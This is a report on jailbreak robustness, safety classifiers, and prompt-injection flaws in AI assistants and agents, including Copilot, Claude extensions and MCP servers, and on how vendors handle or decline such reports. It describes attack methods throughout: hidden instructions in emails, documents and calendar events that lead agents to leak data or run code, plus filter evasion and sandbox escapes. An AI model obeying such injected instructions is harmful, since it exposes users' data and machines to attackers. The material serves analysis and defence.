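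Filters can also miss a harmful task if a user divides it into harmless parts and asks for each in a separate conversation, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship*. One of their examples is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its components can be harmless individually, so a filter that checks them one at a time would find nothing harmful to block.

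Splitting a task into parts only works for an attacker who knows how the parts fit together, and that may be the knowledge they lack. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that will only provide letters of the alphabet. A user could assemble any forbidden text from them, but would have to know the text already. Splitting therefore helps a competent programmer save time more than it helps a novice do something new.

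Glukhov and colleagues also prove a stricter result about filters that read only the model's answers. If the user might know any code for disguising text, and the model can apply that code without mistakes, then any innocent-looking answer might be a harmful one in disguise. The filter must therefore allow everything or block everything. This result doesn't cover filters that also read the request, and the paper doesn't consider filters that examine the model's internal workings.

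A third argument in the paper uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it does something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but note that judging programs is hard in practice as well. The same difficulty applies to virus scanners, which people use because catching most viruses is worthwhile. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful output as a security problem and managing it with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

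*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could disguise a harmful request from a filter that is weaker than the model it protects. Developers want filters to use little computation because a filter may have to check every request. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker could hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

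Ball and colleagues prove that a model exists for which this works. They construct it for the purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. A commercial model would have to look for hidden puzzles in ordinary prompts and solve them, which developers have no obvious reason to train it to do. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Even so, the theorem assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, and a developer can give its own filters that access.

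These results are good reasons not to expect a guarantee against jailbreaks in a general-purpose model. But they don't predict how often real attackers succeed or how much work an attack takes, and a developer can change both.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

Besides training the model to refuse, developers use smaller models called safety classifiers to filter out harmful requests and outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets the threshold for blocking cybersecurity requests. If the threshold were exactly where requests become harmful, every small misjudgement in the attacker's favour would let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore sets it lower, knowingly blocking requests that are probably harmless, and calls this additional range the safety margin.

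The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. An attacker who makes the classifier slightly too lenient may gain access only to requests inside the margin, most of which are harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, and accepted that more users would have reasonable requests refused.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes the routine work of professionals who test networks by attacking them. It also blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", even though it doesn't consider that group highly concerning. Only benign requests, such as debugging, are supposed to pass freely.

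The hospital's consultant can't use Fable 5 for the job. Anthropic says it will block such work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". When requests are worded identically, checking who the customer is may work better than improving the classifier, since the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. But someone with a legitimate job can still misuse the access.

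The cost of a wide margin depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings for its classifier:

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of benign requests flagged | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests stopped per day | 990 | 999 |
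| Harmful requests missed per day | 10 | 1 |
| Benign requests blocked per day | about 500,000 | about 2,000,000 |

The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 1.5 million more benign ones, or roughly 167,000 for each extra harmful request. If each wrongful block wastes one minute, stopping one more harmful request wastes about 2,800 hours. That would clearly be worth it to stop a request that would have helped someone start an epidemic, but clearly not to stop one that would have produced a slightly better phishing email. A developer can reasonably choose a strict setting for biological weapons and a loose one for lesser harms.

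Even under the looser setting, only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful, so the developer can't treat everyone it blocks as a criminal. The figures are also based on separate requests, whereas a determined attacker will rephrase and try again. Unlike in prompt injection, the attacker is the developer's own customer, so the developer can look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier and close them, although the attacker may open new ones.

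A developer can make any classifier look effective by setting it to block more prompts. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that companies publish the rate at which they block benign prompts alongside their results on shared safety tests.

### How much robustness developers have bought

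Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on many model-generated examples of permitted and forbidden content, based on a written list of each called a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts against a version of Claude from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and cost 23.7% more to run.

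In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a version that needs less computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Part of the system reads the model's internal activity, where disguised wording may be less effective. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computation of a simpler design that also judged each answer together with its request. At that refusal rate, the service in the example would block about 50,000 benign requests a day instead of 500,000. Better engineering can therefore sometimes let a developer make a model safer without refusing more requests.

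These are a company's measurements of its own product, but outsiders have seen similar progress. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the institute's attempts to find universal jailbreaks. The testers broke every system, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to investment in engineering.

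The bounty company 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN sells a tool for scanning models, so it benefits if people believe jailbreaks persist, but the counts it reports fell steeply.

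### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ran the broadest comparison between companies in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining their 67 techniques, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They compiled 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

Trying every attack with every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in one field, then on at least half of another 24. The team then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that field and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

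| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure is a statistical lower bound because the search found no successful attack. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack.

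An automated judge decided which attacks had worked. People checked a sample of 600 responses and found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true totals may be higher. The judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The results therefore measure how easily an attacker gets past the safeguards, and a successful attack might still produce advice that doesn't work. That uncertainty seems unlikely to explain the difference between 385 successes and none.

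Timm and colleagues use the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to prevent any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably producing practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The report recommends several layers of defence, because one layer may catch an attack that another misses. These layers include filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity.

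The researchers emphasise that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Failing it means a developer hasn't matched publicly described defences that its competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for a general audience, goes further and calls security today "a choice, not a limit of technology". This is fair for the attacks FAR.AI tried, because two companies stopped all of them, but it is too strong for jailbreaks in general.

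### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol found no universal jailbreaks, but AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the launch, and it developed some of them within hours. OpenAI disclosed AISI's findings in the model's system card, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported. Despite AISI's findings, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's most robust yet.

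Both results can be true. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published the system card, so the attacks AISI had reported may no longer have worked. The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent requests in an ordinary chat, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, whereas AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools.

The most important difference is probably that FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust an attack based on the model's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Human experts can keep adjusting their attacks for hours. Adapted attacks also beat most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, and jailbreak tests on more recent models suggest the same pattern.

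*aiXamine* (2026) is a benchmark that scores models' resistance to attacks from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored about 99 and 97 on two sets of fixed attacks but 75 on an adaptive attack. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on the fixed sets but 20 on the adaptive attack. Claude 4.5 scored 96 on the adaptive attack, so developers can improve resistance to this kind of attack too.

GPT-5.5 resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

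As with GPT-5.5's clean record against injections, a jailbreak test in which every attack fails can't rule out that a small share of attacks would work. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks.

### Blocking a prompt, a family of prompts or the weakness itself

A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have blocked only one prompt. Copying that prompt from a forum will then fail, but a small change of wording may get past the block. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact text but the underlying technique to often still work.

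A developer can instead try to block the whole family of prompts that use the same technique. In rapid-response training, the developer has a language model write many variations on a few examples of a new jailbreak, then trains a classifier to recognise them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*. With one example of each technique, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. The reduction was smaller for attacks that differed more from the examples, at a factor of more than 15. Anthropic also responded to one report about Fable 5 with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests.

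To remove the weakness, developers would have to ensure that no rewording of a harmful request could work. One way is to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that Wolf and colleagues' theorem wouldn't apply to it. This may be practical for a narrow subject that few people need, but in cybersecurity it would remove much of the model's value, because a model has to recognise a software flaw to help repair it. The other way is to build a model that judges every request correctly, but the text alone isn't enough to do this when a harmful request and a legitimate one differ only in who sent them.

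For most reports, the developer has to decide how wide a range of prompts to block and how many legitimate requests to block with them. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and nothing in the evidence contradicts this. But all four companies in FAR.AI's comparison face that limit, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak still ranged from $58 to over $14,200. A company whose model breaks for $58 can't use the limit as an excuse, because its competitors have shown that it could make the attack much more expensive. It might still argue that the jailbroken answers do little harm or that a stricter filter would block too many legitimate users, but it would need evidence for either claim.

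## Grounds on which developers decline a report

Developers who decline a report may say that the attack crossed no security boundary, that the user had accepted the risk or that the product worked as designed. They usually give reasons like these rather than saying that the flaw is hard to fix. How convincing the reasons are depends on who could be hurt and what that person had agreed to.

### No security boundary crossed

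Microsoft decided that John Russell's reports on Copilot, which drew press coverage in January 2026, were out of scope. Russell revealed the system prompt, got a forbidden type of file past Copilot's upload check and ran commands inside its sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot can run code without affecting other systems. According to Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), the company said it may rule a report out of scope because the attack breaches no security boundary, affects only the finder's own environment or reveals only low-privilege information.

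Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced criteria for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities, which extend the company's criteria for ordinary software. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to important. Extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability."

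Russell's attacks harmed no other Copilot users, so the refusal is consistent with these criteria. But Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical, even though that harms only the company. Its rule on system prompts therefore reflects a judgement that they are not worth protecting. According to TecnetOne, OWASP holds that a leaked system prompt matters if it contains sensitive data or if the company relies on it to enforce security rules. Microsoft's criteria make no exception for these cases, although a password leaked through a system prompt might still count under its ordinary rules on disclosure.

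Some experts defended Microsoft for a different reason, saying that the reports described a known limitation of language models. Russell answered that Claude rejects the same inputs, so the problem must be in how Copilot checks what it receives. If he is right, the behaviour is avoidable. But that doesn't answer Microsoft's own argument, because it doesn't show that anyone is harmed when Copilot accepts a disguised file.

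The argument about boundaries also depends on the boundaries holding. Researchers at the security company Eye Security gained root access (full administrative control) inside Copilot's sandbox. They wrote that this gained them "absolutely nothing", because they found no interesting files and no way out. Microsoft nevertheless fixed the flaw and rated it moderate, and it acknowledged the finders but did not pay them. In August 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) described how Rubrik Zero Labs used a single Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. There is no evidence that this escape used anything Russell had found. But a flaw that is harmless inside a sandbox can become useful to an attacker who later finds a way out, which is a good reason to fix such flaws early when they are easy to fix.

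Microsoft's criteria give no severity rating to jailbreak reports about harmful content. The company only decides whether such a report is in scope, based partly on how detailed the model's answer is and how easily people could find the information elsewhere. Content about chemical or biological weapons, for instance, must contain "information not readily available publicly". A jailbreak that extracts a textbook's account of how nerve agents affect the body would probably fail this test, even though it got past the safeguards. Microsoft also reserves the right to classify anything the criteria don't cover at its discretion.

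### The user accepted the risk

GitHub Copilot Chat is a programming assistant that works inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In 2025 the security company Tenable found that files planted in a project folder could make the assistant run a program and send the contents of another file to an outside website. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* acknowledges that the attack failed on some attempts and that some of the actions needed the user's approval, but adds that users may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them.

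Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This feature lets users say whether they trust a folder, and according to The Stack, it disables Copilot's chat in untrusted ones. In Microsoft's view, anyone exposed to the attack had already chosen to trust the folder that contained it. Tenable wrote in its advisory, "A solution will not be released."

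This answer is fair to someone who wrote every file in the folder, but programmers often download other people's projects, and Tenable pointed out that an attacker could plant the files in a project before the victim copied it. A programmer may want Copilot's help because the code is unfamiliar, but to get it they have to trust the whole folder before they know what is in it.

Microsoft could instead require approval for every action, but The Stack notes that this would make the assistant tedious to use. As a compromise, the company lets users select which tools the model may use and requires them to confirm any attempt to read or write files outside the project folder.

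A later entry in the CVE catalogue shows why that last limit matters. *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a version of GitHub Copilot that could reach files outside the folder without the user's approval. An injection could have used this to steal data, and the flaw received a high severity score of 7.5. The distinction between the two cases is reasonable, because a user who trusts one folder has not approved access to the rest of the computer, but it does not protect secrets inside the trusted folder.

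Microsoft may also have reconsidered. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October and told Microsoft, which replied two days later that it was sharing the data with its engineers.

### Outside the threat model

In its reply to LayerX about the calendar attack, Anthropic also cited the user's choice to install the extensions and let them run without asking for permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company described the connection between Claude Desktop and other programs as "a local development tool" that runs in the user's own environment. A spokesperson added that people should be as careful when installing these connections as they are with other third-party software.

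Because developers write their own threat models, calling a report "outside our threat model" is a weak reason by itself to decline it. Anthropic's real argument is about permission, and LayerX disputed it. Claude's extensions install with one click from Anthropic's own marketplace, much like Chrome add-ons, but they have full access to the computer instead of running in a sandbox. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users. It argued that there is no legitimate reason to pass calendar data to a program that runs code unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once.

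The disagreement is about what users agreed to. Someone who connects a calendar lets Claude read events, and someone who installs a tool for running code lets Claude run code for them. Neither decision obviously allows a stranger who can add a calendar event to run code too. The comparison with third-party software doesn't settle this, because being careful about software mostly means checking that its author is trustworthy, and two programs from trustworthy authors could still be dangerous in combination.

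Anthropic has a stronger argument about the permission prompts. Someone who switches off a warning has accepted at least some of the risk, but whether they accepted this particular risk depends on what Anthropic told them at the time.

CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that analysts, security managers and Anthropic all accepted LayerX's facts but disagreed about whether an AI company should ship secure settings or leave each customer to change the settings to suit its business.

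### Working as designed

The extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data. Each connection goes through a small program called an MCP server. When the server runs on the user's machine, the application starts it by running a command. If an attacker can influence that command, the application may run any command the attacker chooses.

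OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this "an architectural design decision" rather than a traditional coding error. The company proposed changes to the protocol itself, including, according to Tom's Hardware, a list of permitted commands and a rule that applications may start only servers declared in advance in a manifest file. According to OX Security's *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system*, Anthropic declined to change the architecture and called the behaviour "expected". That left the companies that build products with MCP to stop attackers from reaching the command.

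Anthropic's answer has some merit. An application can't start a local server without running a program, and most programming languages include a function that runs any command it receives. When a website passes a visitor's text to such a function, people normally blame the website. A list of permitted commands might also block legitimate servers, and attackers might misuse the commands on it.

OX Security's best evidence against this view is that many companies made the same mistake. Its researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that they made more than 30 separate disclosures, which led to 10 CVEs rated high or critical. If so many developers independently use a feature unsafely, a safer default would probably prevent more harm than warning each of them. OX Security also says that the flaw exposes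 over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, but these figures measure how widely people use MCP, not how many of those systems an attacker could reach.

Leaving the problem to other companies has produced uneven results. Tom's Hardware reports that two of the affected products, LiteLLM and Bisheng, had been patched. Flaws in five others were still listed only as "reported", including one in the programming tool Windsurf that let attackers run code without the user clicking anything. Customers of these products are unlikely to know that Anthropic considers the behaviour expected, or that the product's developer was supposed to guard against it.

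### Code that nobody maintains

Anthropic published example MCP servers to show developers how to write their own. One connected models to SQLite, a widely used database. The security company Trend Micro found that this server was open to SQL injection and told Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic answered that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore "out of scope", and it planned no patch.

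Unlike most flaws in language models, this one had a complete and well-known fix, the parameterised query, and Trend Micro told developers how to apply it themselves. The flaw could also lead to prompt injection, since an attacker could use it to store instructions in the database for a model to read later. An AI agent might trust them because they came from an internal source, then use its other tools to steal data.

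Anthropic archived the server on 29 May, almost two weeks before Trend Micro's report, so it was not trying to avoid the report by retiring the code. It had also said that the code was a reference implementation and not meant for production. By then, however, people had copied the code more than 5,000 times, and a patch to the original would not have repaired those copies. A patch would still have protected anyone who copied the code later, and a prominent security notice could have done nearly as much with very little effort.

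The timing was less clear for another example server, which connected models to the messaging service Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* says that on 27 May 2025 its author reported a flaw that leaked private data, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. Anthropic retired the SQLite server on the same day, so the report may not have prompted the decision. Archiving the server does not remove the flaw from computers that already run it.

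People keep installing archived software. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found SQL injection in Anthropic's example server for Postgres databases. The server was supposed to let models read data but not change it, and the flaw removed that restriction. Anthropic had deprecated the server in July 2025, but one version was still being downloaded 21,000 times a week in August. Another developer had patched its own copy, which helped only the people who knew to switch to it.

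Anthropic seems to treat code it still maintains differently. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (January 2026) described several flaws in an example server for Git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. Attackers could exploit the flaws through prompt injection to reach files and, in some cases, run code. The flaws affected default installations released before 18 December 2025, which implies that later releases were unaffected.

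### What was different about the flaws that vendors fixed

Vendors have fixed many prompt injections, including some similar to ones they refused to fix. In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an outsider sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background and retrieved sensitive information from the company's internal files, without the victim clicking anything. Researchers at the security company Aim Security, who found the flaw, spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, but more problems emerged in May, and Aim Security waited for a full fix before publishing.

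Reprompt, an attack that Varonis found, required the victim to click one link to Copilot. The attacker could then keep asking Copilot for personal information, even after the victim had closed the chat. Examples on the Cloud Security Alliance's website include where the victim lived, which files they had opened that day and what holidays they had planned. According to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. Neither company knew of any criminal use. The attack affected only the personal version of Copilot, not the one for businesses.

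EchoLeak and Reprompt demonstrated the theft of someone else's data, which may be why Microsoft treated them differently from Russell's reports. This doesn't explain the other refusals, because Tenable's attack sent out the contents of a file and LayerX's gave an attacker control of the whole computer.

It may also matter whether the vendor can repair something outside the model. CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, let attackers take private source code and passwords. Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft*, gives its severity as 9.6. The stolen data left through the system that displayed images, so GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying them, according to the software company MintMCP. The model was presumably as easy to fool as before, but attackers could no longer get data out that way. A flaw is much easier to fix when such a repair is possible, but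 the vendor may still decline, as Anthropic did with the SQLite server, which it could have repaired with a standard technique.

Publicity explains less than one might expect about which reports developers act on. GitHub disabled images in August 2025, two months before the press covered CamoLeak, and Aim Security kept EchoLeak private until Microsoft had fixed it. The prospect of publication may have made GitHub and Microsoft act faster. But the calendar attack received plenty of press coverage, and Anthropic still declined to act.

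What the victim had done beforehand probably best explains why developers fixed some of these flaws and declined to fix others. The victims of EchoLeak and Reprompt had received an email or clicked a link while using Copilot normally, and Microsoft could not easily say they had agreed to the consequences. The flaws in the Git server likewise affected people who had kept the default settings. In the cases that Tenable and LayerX reported, the vendor could point to a folder the user had trusted or a tool the user had installed. In the MCP case, the vendor could point to another company that had built the product.

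These cases are not a representative sample, because most involve Microsoft or Anthropic and the public hears mainly about reports whose finders chose to publish. Microsoft also doesn't apply its own criteria rigidly. It rated Varonis's SearchLeak attack on Copilot "critical" even though it needed one click, which would normally get the lower rating of "important". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak exposed emails, security codes and stored files, so the higher rating seems sensible.

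### Partial fixes, delays and lost messages

Some vendors accept that a flaw exists but fail to remove it. On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy published an attack on Copilot in Word. Hidden instructions in one document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a report it was drafting, then copy the instructions into the finished report. When someone used that report as a source for another, the same thing happened, even though the original document was gone.

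The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) gives Måløy's account of Microsoft's response. He had reported the attack 144 days earlier, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first mitigation blocked his original wording, and its second moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said that modified instructions worked on GPT-5.6 the next day, and that attacks of this type still worked when he published.

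Microsoft did not refuse this report, and its two attempts at a repair may have stopped some attackers. The attack is also limited because it spreads only when a user asks Copilot to draft or edit something with an infected document among its sources. But The Hacker News found no CVE or separate advisory from Microsoft, so a company that relies on Copilot for its quarterly figures could easily be unaware of the problem. With a formal refusal, Måløy would at least have known that no further repair was coming.

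Slow handling can also look like a refusal to outsiders. Tenable first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub insisted that reports go through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable said it couldn't use. Four weeks later, Tenable noticed that, under the project's instructions, reports should go to Microsoft. Microsoft opened a case the same day and asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable didn't see the request until 4 September.

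Microsoft answered 58 days after receiving the report, and spent about half of that time waiting for Tenable. GitHub can fairly be blamed for sending a finder to the wrong place, and Tenable for not checking its messages, but neither mistake affects whether Workspace Trust was a good reason to decline.

A slow response can still end in a repair. Microsoft took 135 days to patch Reprompt. TechRadar reports that Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch, its other chain of flaws in Copilot, in December 2025 and that the fix came in August 2026. Both fixes took longer than a 90-day embargo would allow. When a developer declines to fix a flaw, even with a good explanation, users stay exposed indefinitely, although they can take precautions if they hear about the refusal.

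### When accepting a risk is defensible

Declining to fix a flaw can be a proper risk acceptance, but only if it is more than a way to close a report. The decision is easier to defend if it meets five conditions:

1. The developer has assessed how likely the attack is, how much damage it could do and who would suffer.
2. A named person with enough authority has made the decision and answers for it.
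3. The people exposed to the risk know about it.
4. Other controls reduce the likelihood of an attack or the damage it does.
5. A date or an event will make the developer look at the decision again.

The fifth condition matters particularly for AI products because they change quickly. A decision that was sensible when an assistant could only read a calendar may be reckless once it can also run code. A new capability, a sharp rise in the number of users or the first known attack by criminals could trigger a review.

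Anthropic's public replies about the calendar attack and the SQLite server meet some of these conditions. The company may have done more internally, but users and people who report flaws can't rely on that.

| Condition | Calendar attack on Claude | SQLite example server |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Anthropic explained what the attack requires, but gave no estimate of the damage | Anthropic called the code an archived demonstration, but did not address the risk to people using copies |
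| Owner | A spokesperson answered; Anthropic named no decision-maker | Anthropic named no decision-maker |
| Notice | Anthropic advised caution in a comment to the press | Anthropic marked the code as archived and not for production |
| Other controls | Permission prompts, which users can turn off | None from Anthropic; Trend Micro published repair instructions |
| Review | Anthropic gave no date or event | Anthropic gave no date or event |

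A vendor can meet the second condition by saying which role made the decision and how a finder can appeal. It doesn't need to name the employee, since that could expose them to harassment. The missing review is harder to excuse, because LayerX wrote that Anthropic had decided not to fix the flaw "at this time", but neither company said what would have to change for Anthropic to fix it.

The most important gap in the calendar case is the lack of adequate warning to users. A comment in a trade magazine will reach few of the 10,000 people using the extensions. Anthropic could warn them when they allow a tool to run without asking permission, with a message such as "anyone who can add an event to your calendar may be able to run programs on this computer". Some people would still turn the prompts off, but they would know the risk.

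Anthropic's decision on the SQLite server is easier to defend for the original code. Developers who ignored the label had fair warning, and a company can't maintain every example it has ever published. The assessment is weaker because Anthropic's answer addressed the status of the code, while the danger came from thousands of copies that other people might be running.

### Who bears the risk

The main objection to all these refusals is that the vendor accepts a risk that falls mostly on other people. If an attacker takes over a computer through Claude, the computer's owner loses the files, while Anthropic loses at most some reputation. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the calendar attack, said that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to be productive, yet their makers "don't see themselves responsible" when someone abuses that access. He wants AI companies to adopt a "shared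 responsibility" model that sets out who secures each part of a product.

Vendors can reply that customers choose the permissions and want the capabilities those permissions allow. An assistant that reads a calendar and runs programs can do work that a more restricted one can't, and nobody has to install it. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* describes security and usefulness as directly competing. LayerX itself advises avoiding these connections on systems where security matters, which also assumes that customers can decide for themselves.

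This reply is persuasive when the person who gives permission understands the danger and would be the one harmed. It is also more persuasive when removing the danger would make Claude much less useful, which might not be true in the calendar case. Claude could ask for confirmation only when an outsider's text is about to cause code to run. Most users would rarely see that prompt, so they would be less likely to approve it out of habit.

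The reply does not hold for people who never gave permission. Suppose a lawyer connects Claude to her calendar and lets it run programs without asking. An attacker who takes over her computer can read her clients' files, but the clients gave no permission and may not know that she uses Claude. Customers whose data is stored in a service built on a flawed copy of the SQLite server are in the same position. They are protected only if someone else decides to act, and the vendor is often the only one that knows about the flaw in time.

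## What bounty programmes pay for and what they exclude

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws, and its published scope lists what it will and won't consider. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all pay for reports of some attacks on their AI products but exclude jailbreaks from their main public programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a few kinds of jailbreak through separate programmes that researchers must apply to join.

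### Google pays for harm to a victim

Google has published criteria for reports about its AI products since 2023. At first, it accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. Unlike Microsoft, it also accepted leaks of system prompts that contained sensitive information. It excluded jailbreaks, which it described as producing forbidden content "in your own session", and harmful answers that people could already find online.

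A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the attacker's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
2. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same one.
3. There may be "an infinite number of possible jailbreaks" for any model, and stopping all of them may be completely infeasible.

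The first reason is a poor guide to danger, because the victims of a serious jailbreak are mostly people outside the conversation. The third is true as far as anyone knows, but Google already paid for other weaknesses that it didn't expect to eliminate. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, described abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" and called for protections that limit abuse at scale. For example, Google would pay for a way to get large numbers of fake reviews past its defences on Google Maps, but not for a report of one business with fake reviews. Rewards ran from $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely the attack was and how much harm it could do.

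Google could have treated jailbreaks the same way, by paying for new techniques and ignoring individual bad answers. This would be difficult because two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same tendency in the model, whereas Google can probably tell two methods of faking reviews apart by which defence each one gets past. Google seems to have regarded this as a problem to work on, because it planned to fund selected researchers to study how to classify jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

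In October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers of product. The flagship tier includes the Gemini apps and the AI features in Google Search, the standard tier includes tools such as AI Studio, and the lowest tier covers most other AI features. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For an attack that steals sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in the flagship and standard tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest. Lesser flaws, such as those that help with phishing, earn up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The $30,000 in the title includes bonuses for exceptional reports.

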